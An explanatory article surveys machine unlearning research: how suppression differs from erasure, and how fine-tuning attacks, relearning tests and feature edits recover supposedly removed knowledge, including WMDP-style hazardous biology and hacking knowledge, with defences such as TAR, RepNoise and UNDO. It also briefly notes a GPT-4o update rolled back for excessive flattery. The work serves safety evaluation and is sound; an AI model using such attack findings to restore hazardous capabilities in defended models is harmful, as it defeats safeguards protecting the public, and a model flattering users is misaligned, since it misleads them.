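# Provable guarantees that a neural network has erased, not only suppressed, what it learned

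## What suppression and erasure mean, and how further training tells them apart

Machine unlearning tries to remove part of what a trained neural network learned without retraining it from scratch. A developer might want a chatbot to lose a private person's medical history, the text of a novel, or instructions for growing a pathogen. Asking the chatbot for the information is a weak test, because a network can stop giving an answer while its internal numbers still make the answer easy to bring back. This is called suppression. Erasure is the stronger condition that nothing in those numbers makes the knowledge easier to regain than if the network had never learned it. Most unlearning methods come with evidence of suppression at best, which does not prove erasure.

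### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers used in these calculations are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Given a piece of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in a passage, reads off the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss, usually −log p, which is large when p is small. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it:

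new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. Each update is called a training step.

A training step on a passage about Marie Curie shifts weights that passages about chemistry, Poland and French grammar also shift. Training therefore doesn't store a fact in a place of its own, where it could be deleted like a row in a database. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give this as a main reason unlearning is hard, since changing one fact can damage others that share its weights.

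Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from already trained weights, usually with a small dataset. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an altered goal. Gradient ascent, the simplest, flips the sign in the formula above so that the loss on the unwanted text goes up. According to Shankar and colleagues, this sends the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and it leaves the network's representations (the numbers it computes between input and output) largely intact.

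### What people want removed, and the model they would like instead

Much of the demand for erasure comes from law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people require deletion of their personal data in certain circumstances, such as after they withdraw consent. It also cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over training on its articles. The other motive is safety, since a model trained on texts about biological agents or hacking techniques may be able to help someone use them.

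Researchers usually restate such a request in terms of data. The forget set is the data, or the facts, that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. The ideal result is the retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a model with billions of weights at every request is too expensive, so the retrained model serves mainly as a standard of comparison, and experimenters build it at small scale.

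A model retrained without the forget set can still answer some questions about it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a dataset of shapes from which someone removes two circles and a star. Plenty of circles remain, so the retrained model still classifies circles correctly and fails only on the star. If a method leaves a model unable to answer anything about the forget set, it may therefore have removed more than retraining would. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, similarly criticize common benchmarks for giving a perfect forgetting score to a model that refuses every question, when the retrained model would often be partly right. They would reserve "unlearning" for matching the retrained model and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

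All this assumes that someone can specify the forget set. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song has no list of the quotations and near-copies scattered through the training text, and Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that forget sets built by simple text matching often lead to only weak suppression. The forget set is even harder to specify for a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the right comparison for removing a concept is a model trained without any example of it, including examples missing from the forget set. For a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, and then it is also unclear what the retrained model would be. A proof of erasure is limited in the same way, because it covers only the forget set that was specified.

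### The relearning test

Unlearned models often regain the lost knowledge after brief fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning by an adversary has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this "savings effect" in speech-recognition networks. They trained networks on German and then switched abruptly to French, and recognition of German fell almost to the level that shuffled input gives. When they trained the networks on German again, the networks reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14 per cent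 fewer steps than networks that had trained only on French. They also beat networks that had gone from English to French, so a general benefit of earlier training on another language cannot explain the result. The advantage shrank most when the experimenters swapped the earliest layers with those of a French-only network. The networks had lost German through ordinary forgetting, not deliberate removal, and they kept a trace of it that the standard accuracy measure did not reveal.

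A relearning test applies the same idea to a model after unlearning. Suppose a language model trained on a company's handbook answers 90 per cent of questions about it. The developer applies an unlearning method to this model and trains another model without the handbook. Someone then fine-tunes both models on the same pages of the handbook, with the same settings, and counts the steps each model takes to reach 90 per cent.

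| Model | Steps to reach 90 per cent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Unlearned | 20 |
| Retrained | 500 |

The original model needed 0 steps and the unlearned model needed 20, so unlearning had some effect, but either suppression or erasure could have caused the increase. The retrained model needed 500, which shows that the original model's knowledge came from the handbook. If the retrained model had also needed 0 steps, it could have answered from the retain set, and there would have been nothing to erase. Erasure would have put the unlearned model near the retrained model's 500 steps. It needed 480 fewer, so the unlearning method suppressed the handbook and did not erase it.

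Such a count is a recovery time. It depends on both the model and the fine-tuning procedure, so changing the learning rate or the pages changes all three numbers. Retrained models also differ from one another, because their starting weights and the order of training examples are random. A careful experimenter therefore trains several, as Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did in *Erased, but Not Gone*, where they trained ten.

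Two models with identical outputs can need very different numbers of fine-tuning steps, because each step depends on the gradient, which outputs alone do not determine. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs a × b × x for an input x of +1 or −1. The output is always 0 both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when both weights are 0, so querying these two networks cannot tell them apart. Fine-tuning either network to output x means minimizing the loss ½(ab − 1)², whose slope is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. In the first network the slopes are −1 and 0, so one step with learning rate 1 gives a = 1 and b = 1, and the network then outputs x exactly. In the second network both slopes are 0, so fine-tuning never changes the weights.

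*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model until its outputs nearly matched those of a model that had never trained on the unwanted data, on both the forget set and the retain set. The paper reports that the fine-tuned model still relearned significantly faster than the model it imitated. Jang and Lee (2026) accordingly argue in *Suppression or Deletion* that tests based on outputs cannot verify deletion, and that evaluators have to examine the representations.

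A relearning test can refute erasure but cannot prove it. A network that relearns faster than retrained models has not erased what it learned, but one that shows no head start in the test may still relearn much faster under a fine-tuning procedure that nobody tried.

Recovery time can vary greatly between retraining procedures. Rosati and colleagues taught a task to BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and then scrubbed it out. The scrubbed model took about 252 steps to recover the task, while a model that had never been taught it took about 75 to learn it, so by this measure the scrubbed model looked better than erased. Then, in one run, they multiplied one group of weights by 32 and divided a partner group by 32. The network uses the two groups only as a product, so every output stayed the same, but the gradients changed and recovery fell from 280 steps to 25. Slow recovery under one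 procedure is therefore weak evidence that recovery will be slow under another. The speedup does not show that knowledge of the task survived the scrubbing, since the same rescaling might also speed up a never-taught model. Yong and colleagues give a similar warning about their own test, which compares the representations of unlearned image classifiers with those of retrained ones. They treat a mismatch as evidence against forgetting, but do not take a match as proof of it.

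### Who holds the weights

How much this matters depends on who can do the fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and undo suppression by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model, and that nobody can monitor what they do with it or recall the copies. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when outside evaluation in April 2025 found an update excessively flattering. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

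If the developer keeps the weights, outsiders can usually only send prompts, and suppression becomes a real defence. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and patch the model when a prompt gets around the suppression. Shankar and colleagues judge this defence adequate against casual extraction attempts, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers try to make the model relearn what was suppressed, though on data the developer can inspect.

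Surveys disagree about which requests need erasure. Ren and colleagues suggest that deletion law may require erasure, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Shankar and colleagues treat erasure as the minimum for hazardous knowledge, but accept suppression for copyrighted text that a model might recite. Specifying who has the weights resolves much of the disagreement. Suppressing pathogen instructions may be enough when users can reach the model only through a monitored service, but it is nearly useless when they can download the weights. A legal duty to delete may apply regardless of who has access, in which case even a developer with well-guarded weights would have to show that the data's influence is gone.

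Even after erasure, a model can use the erased information if a prompt supplies it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ignorant of biological threats could answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer.

### Relative and absolute guarantees

A proof about relearning can give a relative or an absolute guarantee. A relative guarantee shows that the unlearned model relearns about as fast as a retrained model would, however fast that is. An absolute guarantee shows that regaining the knowledge takes at least a stated amount of training. In the invented example, a relative guarantee would put the unlearned model's recovery time near 500 steps, while an absolute guarantee would show that no fine-tuning procedure in a stated class can recover the knowledge in fewer than, say, 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues call an absolute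 bound a certificate and require it to hold for every attack in the class.

Neither guarantee implies the other. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models from scratch after removing the documents with the most medical content, about a fifth of the text. Their largest filtered model, with roughly a billion weights, needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the length of a novel, to predict medical research text as well as a model trained on everything. If that filtered model is the standard of comparison, even a perfect relative guarantee would ensure resistance to only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. They also trained a model on the same filtered text while applying gradient ascent to some of the removed documents at regular intervals. It needed more than twenty times as much fine-tuning. A relative guarantee would not describe this model, because it is harder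 to teach than one trained on filtered text alone. It has no absolute guarantee either, since the figure comes from the attacks they ran and a better attack could lower it.

Someone who asks a company to delete their records wants the model that would exist if the company had never held them, and a relative guarantee provides this. A government worried about pathogen instructions gains little from that guarantee if the retrained model could learn them in an afternoon. It needs an absolute guarantee that sets a high minimum on the effort required to learn them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. They add that even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may be broken in minutes for tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable training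 data would hinder an attacker.

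## Tests that try to bring forgotten knowledge back

If the fine-tuning data in a relearning test contains the answers, a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. For example, if an unlearned model is fine-tuned on a sentence saying that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and then gives the right year, it may have retained the year or just learned it from the sentence. Comparing it with a model retrained without that fact would settle the question, but retraining a large language model is seldom practical. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separated the two explanations with less computation by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others.

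### Training on some facts and testing on others

The test uses a list of facts that the model knew before unlearning and that nobody could guess from one another. Dates of twentieth-century events nearly meet the second condition. The experimenters apply an unlearning method to the whole list, fine-tune the model on one part, T, and then ask about the other part, V. Since T doesn't contain the answers to V, a model that starts answering V correctly must still have had those answers in its weights after unlearning. Fine-tuning on T can bring them back because the unlearning method suppressed both parts in the same way, so training that weakens the suppression of T also weakens the suppression of V.

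To check that T contains no information about V, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They then took a model that had not been trained on any of these people and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and facts it had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The facts came from event dates, from exam questions, and from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. T held 628 questions and V held 157. They tested three unlearning methods:

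- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's representations of unwanted text towards random values.
- A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5 per cent. Then they fine-tuned for six passes through T at each of six learning rates and kept the best result. The unlearned models scored at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored on V after the same fine-tuning. Guessing raises this ratio, but not enough to matter much. If the original model scored 60 per cent, pure guessing would give a ratio of about 42 per cent.

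Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates. This suggests that the need to spare the retain set does not fully explain why the methods failed.

The methods looked better on facts that the model had learned late. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning before unlearning them, recovery fell below 35 per cent for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. This was only one dataset, but robustness on the popular benchmark TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, because TOFU also teaches a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then has it unlearn them.

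Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss hidden facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering the facts in T might leave those in V hidden. They built a model roughly like this by teaching it birthdays in the first half of its layers and then suppressing only certain people's birthdays in the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on some of them raised it to 83 per cent on the others. The test worked on this model, but it cannot cover a skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent facts.

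### Fine-tuning on harmless text

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had tried fine-tuning on data that an attacker could get more easily, including public text on a related subject. They trained a model on text about Harry Potter, applied unlearning, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, but "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning. On this task and a similar one with TOFU's fictitious authors, the fine-tuned models produced the missing names in more than 70 per cent of cases when unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier.

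They also ran the test on WMDP, fine-tuning the models on general-knowledge text that did not answer the test questions. GPT-4 rated the models' written answers from 1 to 10. A model unlearned by gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before fine-tuning and 6.2 after, close to the original model's score. Fine-tuning readily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences, so RMU would have seemed robust in a study that used only sentence completion.

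A small experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how fine-tuning on text that omits a forgotten answer can restore it. They made a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They then applied gradient ascent until the model never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, even though "Mark" did not appear in this text. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought it back in every trial. With three repetitions it came back in 23 per cent of trials, and with one it never did. Gradient ascent had made both names unlikely but had not removed the link between them.

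An attacker may not need text on the right topic, although the results above seem to imply that one does. A later benchmark called BLUR also concluded that on-topic text was needed, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced much of BLUR's result to its procedure. BLUR fine-tuned for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps, and it measured recovery only at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

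They then compared the effects of topic and sentence form on TOFU, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. After unlearning, the model could no longer answer questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the set with matching wording recovered the names within a few steps, while the on-topic set recovered nothing, even though its questions contained the names that the model had to produce.

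To explain this, they measured the model's loss separately on the stock phrase in each answer ("The full name of the author is") and on the name. As unlearning went on, the loss on the stock phrase grew faster than the loss on the name. The model had mainly lost the ability to begin the answer, and any text with the same wording restored it. Deeb and Roger's exam-question result fits this account, since their T and V came from different subjects but shared a question format.

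Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the names were the main thing its sentences had in common. After 50 steps of unlearning on this varied set, fine-tuning on similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its other abilities. Paraphrasing makes unlearning more targeted, but this result does not establish that the facts were erased. The model had learned them through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way are easier to unlearn.

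### Damage that reverses and damage that does not

Accuracy after unlearning is a very poor predictor of what fine-tuning can recover. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 consecutive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, using gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. They did this at two learning rates, then fine-tuned each resulting model on everything it had been made to forget.

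| Yi-6B | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| Lower learning rate, unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Lower learning rate, after relearning | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Higher learning rate, unlearned | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Higher learning rate, after relearning | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Both unlearned models were useless, but only the first recovered after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the forget set rose from 9.1 to 80.0 per cent, but this could include new learning because the model was fine-tuned on the forget set itself. Some models in the study ended with higher accuracy than the original. The rise in retain-set accuracy from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent is more convincing evidence of recovery, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the retain set. That ability must have survived in the weights while the model appeared to have lost it.

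Xu and colleagues found a difference in representations, before fine-tuning, between the model that later recovered the forgotten knowledge and the one that did not. They measured how far the average representation had moved along its two main directions of variation. On forget-set text, the distance was about 12 for the first model and about 133 for the second.

A developer wants damage that cannot be reversed and that affects only the forget set. Xu and colleagues never saw this in their main experiments, where fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights, which lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on retained text raised it only to 46.9 per cent, and they call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". With a different setting of the method, fine-tuning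 on unrelated text raised accuracy from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent. Neither test used any of the forget set for fine-tuning, so the results show only what an attacker without the forgotten material can do. Accuracy on the retain set had also dropped, by about 10 points in the first case and 14 in the second.

### Restoring features without fine-tuning

Another way to look for suppressed knowledge, besides fine-tuning, is to edit a network's representations while it runs. Jang and Lee did this with image classifiers. They started with a network pretrained on a large image collection, trained it to recognize ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to remove one class, such as birds.

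They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation down into many features, of which only a few are active for any image. They picked the features most specific to birds. For each bird picture they then shifted these features in the unlearned network towards their values in the original:

edited value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

Jang and Lee counted the class as suppressed if the later layers then classified the picture as a bird. For eight of the 12 methods, editing at least one layer raised accuracy on the removed class above 80 per cent, both for birds and for a class in a second dataset. Training on random labels had cut bird accuracy to 0, and the edit raised it to 100 per cent. Only EU-K, a method that resets some layers, stayed at 0 throughout.

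One of the eight was retraining. Jang and Lee retrained the pretrained network on the other nine classes, and the edit then raised its bird accuracy from 0 to as much as 99.6 per cent. They conclude that the network had kept bird features from pretraining. This is plausible, and it means that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint is not the same as retraining from scratch. The result also raises a doubt about the test, because the edit adds information from the original network, amplified tenfold. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn those features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network still computes the features itself. EU-K's score is also ambiguous, because resetting layers may have removed the knowledge, or it may have left a network that represents birds differently and cannot use the original's features. Jang and Lee caution that sparse autoencoders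 can find features even in networks with random weights.

### How many steps recovery takes

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured recovery times for nine published defences on the biology part of WMDP. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through each defence and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60 per cent, with three runs at each of five learning rates.

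The table shows six of the defences at three of the learning rates. RMU and gradient difference are discussed above. NPO (negative preference optimization) is a more stable relative of gradient ascent, and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) steers the model towards harmless text. RepNoise and TAR are meant specifically to resist fine-tuning. For comparison, Rosati and colleagues included the unmodified Llama model and Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training text.

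| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2 | over 510 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered data (different base model) | 40.8 | not reported | over 510 | 126 |

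At the highest learning rate, all nine defended models passed 60 per cent accuracy within 20 to 66 steps. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine had not passed it after 510 steps. An experimenter who tried only the lowest rate would have judged TAR very strong, because its accuracy rose only from 29.0 to 30.7 per cent. An attacker can choose the rate, so the smallest number of steps in each row matters most.

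Even the shortest recovery time measured is only an upper limit on the true recovery time, because a faster procedure may exist. Further tests can only reduce this limit, and a test that recovers nothing sets no limit. Setting a lower limit would require an absolute guarantee, which Rosati and colleagues also attempt to prove.

The result also depends on how many steps the test allows. At the highest rate, TAR would have passed a test that stopped after 50 steps but failed one that ran for 100. Starting accuracy complicates comparisons between rows. The unmodified model had to gain only 12 percentage points to reach 60 per cent, while ELM had to gain almost 40, so the difference between 10 and 20 steps doesn't show that ELM removed anything. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this possible distortion, but point out that all the earlier defences eventually reached the target, whatever their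 starting accuracy.

The model trained on filtered data began at 40.8 per cent, higher than any of the unlearned models, but still took about 126 steps. This would be expected if it had to learn material that the others only had to recover. However, it is a different base model, so other differences in its training may explain some of the gap. It also passed 60 per cent at only one learning rate, the highest tested, and a higher rate might have been faster.

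### Methods that claim more resistance

Two studies from 2026 propose explanations for such quick recovery and build methods on them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the directions in which a model's representations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across texts, and many minor ones account for the rest. They found that common unlearning methods mostly move representations along the dominant directions, and that fine-tuning often undoes more than 90 per cent of this movement. Movement along the minor directions lasted longer.

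A simplified model of training gives the reason. If representations vary along a direction with variance σ², the share of the unlearning that T fine-tuning steps undo in that direction is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another, and ten steps undo 90 per cent of the change along it. The same ten steps undo only about 2 per cent along the other, which would need 1,000 steps to reach 90 per cent. The formula treats the network as approximately linear, so it explains the pattern but does not guarantee any particular recovery time.

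Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on the hacking questions in WMDP with Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 57.6 per cent. RMU cut accuracy to 28.7 per cent, and fine-tuning returned it to 54.6. The best variant of the new method cut accuracy to 25.9 per cent with almost no loss of general knowledge, and fine-tuning raised it to only 31.6. Much of this improvement came from an earlier technique included in that variant, which removes dominant directions from the gradient. With that technique but without the new method, accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.2 per cent. The new method on its own hardly helped RMU, which still recovered to 53.9 per cent. A final accuracy of 31.6 per cent is close to guessing and is the strongest result here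 against Deeb and Roger's test. However, the analysis predicts that recovery along minor directions will still occur, only more slowly.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, looked at which weights unlearning changes. During fine-tuning, a weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies. If that input is zero across the retain set, the gradient is also zero, and fine-tuning on retained text cannot restore the weight. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it changes weights whose inputs are active on the forget set and near zero on the retain set.

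They turned this into a score that requires no fine-tuning. A weight's importance to the forget set is its size multiplied by the ratio of its input's activity on forget-set text to its activity on retain-set text. Importance to the retain set uses the inverse ratio. The score, called the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap, is

similarity(squared weight changes, forget importance) − similarity(squared weight changes, retain importance)

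Across 30 unlearned models, higher scores were associated with less recovery. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Earlier work had proposed the total distance the weights moved as a predictor, but its correlation was only −0.36. The score separates selective edits from diffuse ones well, but ranks diffuse ones only coarsely. The reasoning behind the score is also weaker when the attacker has some of the forget set, because that text reactivates the silent inputs.

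Chen and colleagues also set the weights that matter most to the forget set to zero. On Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP hacking questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and fine-tuning on retained text left it at 41.7. RMU's accuracy rose from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent under the same fine-tuning. But 42.9 per cent is well above guessing, so the model still showed some of the knowledge before anyone tried to recover the rest. Zeroing the weights also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark, which tests general knowledge, from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent.

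### Reapplying an unlearning update

A provider who keeps the weights can respond to relearning after it happens. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed an unlearning method called K-FADE, which corrects gradient ascent for its side effects:

new weights = old weights + step size × G⁻¹ × gradient of the forget-set loss

The matrix G estimates how much each change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter those outputs most. On Zephyr 7B, K-FADE lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent and changed the model's ordinary answers less than RMU or ELM did.

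None of the three unlearning methods, RMU, ELM and K-FADE, survived fine-tuning. After 200 steps, nearly all of the lost accuracy had returned. For RMU and ELM, even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia text, but not against harmless biology papers.

McKinney and colleagues then saved the unlearning update, which is the weights after unlearning minus the weights before, and added it to a fine-tuned model. This lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions again, even in models fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's update worked better than those of the other methods. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could do this cheaply after each customer's job, which would at least partly restore the suppression in the customer's model. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it themselves can leave the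 update off.

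## Experiments that compare unlearned models with models that never learned

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs and still relearn faster. The experiment used language models small enough to train from scratch several times, so the researchers could compare the unlearned model directly with a retrained one.

### Matching the outputs of a model that never saw Korean

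The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained another model of the same design on the English alone. Korean was the forget set, so the English-only model served as the retrained model.

They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one. This kind of training is called distillation. A student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, instead of from the token that really came next. At each position in a text, the loss is

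sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two models agree on every token. Half of the text was Korean, so the bilingual model learned to predict Korean as badly as a model that had never seen any. By the end of training the loss was close to zero.

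The researchers also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model on the same text. They then fine-tuned all three models, whose outputs were nearly identical, on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the best result at each step. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model at every learning rate. The student with random starting weights learned it at almost the same speed as the English-only model.

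An arithmetic version of the experiment, using models with 300 million weights, gave the same pattern. The original model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems. The retrained model was trained on extra English text in place of multiplication and division. After the original model was trained to imitate the retrained one, it still relearned multiplication and division faster than either the retrained model or a student that had started from random weights.

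Both students were trained on the same text to imitate the same teacher, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. Imitation changed the original model's behavior on Korean, but Korean was still easy to recover from its weights.

The two students' outputs were nearly identical, so a test based only on outputs would have to pass both or fail both. An unusual prompt might still have told them apart, but the earlier example of two-weight networks shows that even a perfect match in outputs would not prove erasure. No test of outputs alone can therefore certify erasure, however many prompts it uses.

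### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who already had a retrained model would use it, so the researchers asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could replace the retrained one as the teacher. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student of the same size with random starting weights.

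The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the retrained model. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the MaxEnt teacher kept about 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher kept 62 per cent on the first pair and 6.8 per cent on the second, and its student was less resistant to relearning. One likely reason is that a student learns whatever abilities remain in its teacher's outputs, including any multiplication that unlearning failed to suppress.

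This procedure needs far less labelling than filtering the training data, which requires someone to classify all of it. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, and distillation needed none. But the student took as many training steps as the original model had. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces this cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

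1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to obtain a suppressed model.
2. Copy the suppressed model and mix its weights with random numbers.
3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy works again.

The second step uses the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × N

where N is a set of random numbers of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy is a completely new network.

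The researchers stopped distillation when the copy reached 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They scored robustness on a scale from 0, for a model that had only been unlearned, to 1, for the retrained model. In the Korean experiment, robustness and computation rose together roughly linearly as α increased, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, the benefit was not substantial until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's robustness with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining required.

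The noise contributed less than the method's name suggests. Most of these runs used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 become 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212, nearly all of which comes from the old weight. With β = 0, the step only shrinks every weight by the same factor. Dividing by that factor would restore the suppressed model exactly, so shrinking erases nothing by itself. Any erasure has to happen during distillation, as training rebuilds the damaged network.

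*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes repeating the mixing step, on the argument that the weights will eventually resemble a fresh initialization. If each round replaced a fifth of every weight and nothing else changed, each weight would retain about 11 per cent of its original value after ten rounds.

### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

The researchers also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, using the biology and hacking questions in WMDP. They attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them with various data mixtures, question formats, text lengths and learning rates. In some attacks they first shrank and perturbed the weights slightly, which worked especially well against RepNoise. For both subjects, UNDO made models unlearned with RMU or MaxEnt slower to relearn.

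General ability fell more than in the small experiments. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. These runs used α = 0.25 and no noise. Stronger damage was hard to repair. MMLU accuracy was 55 per cent originally, and after repair it was 49 per cent at α = 0.25, 37 per cent at α = 0.35 and 25 per cent, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6.

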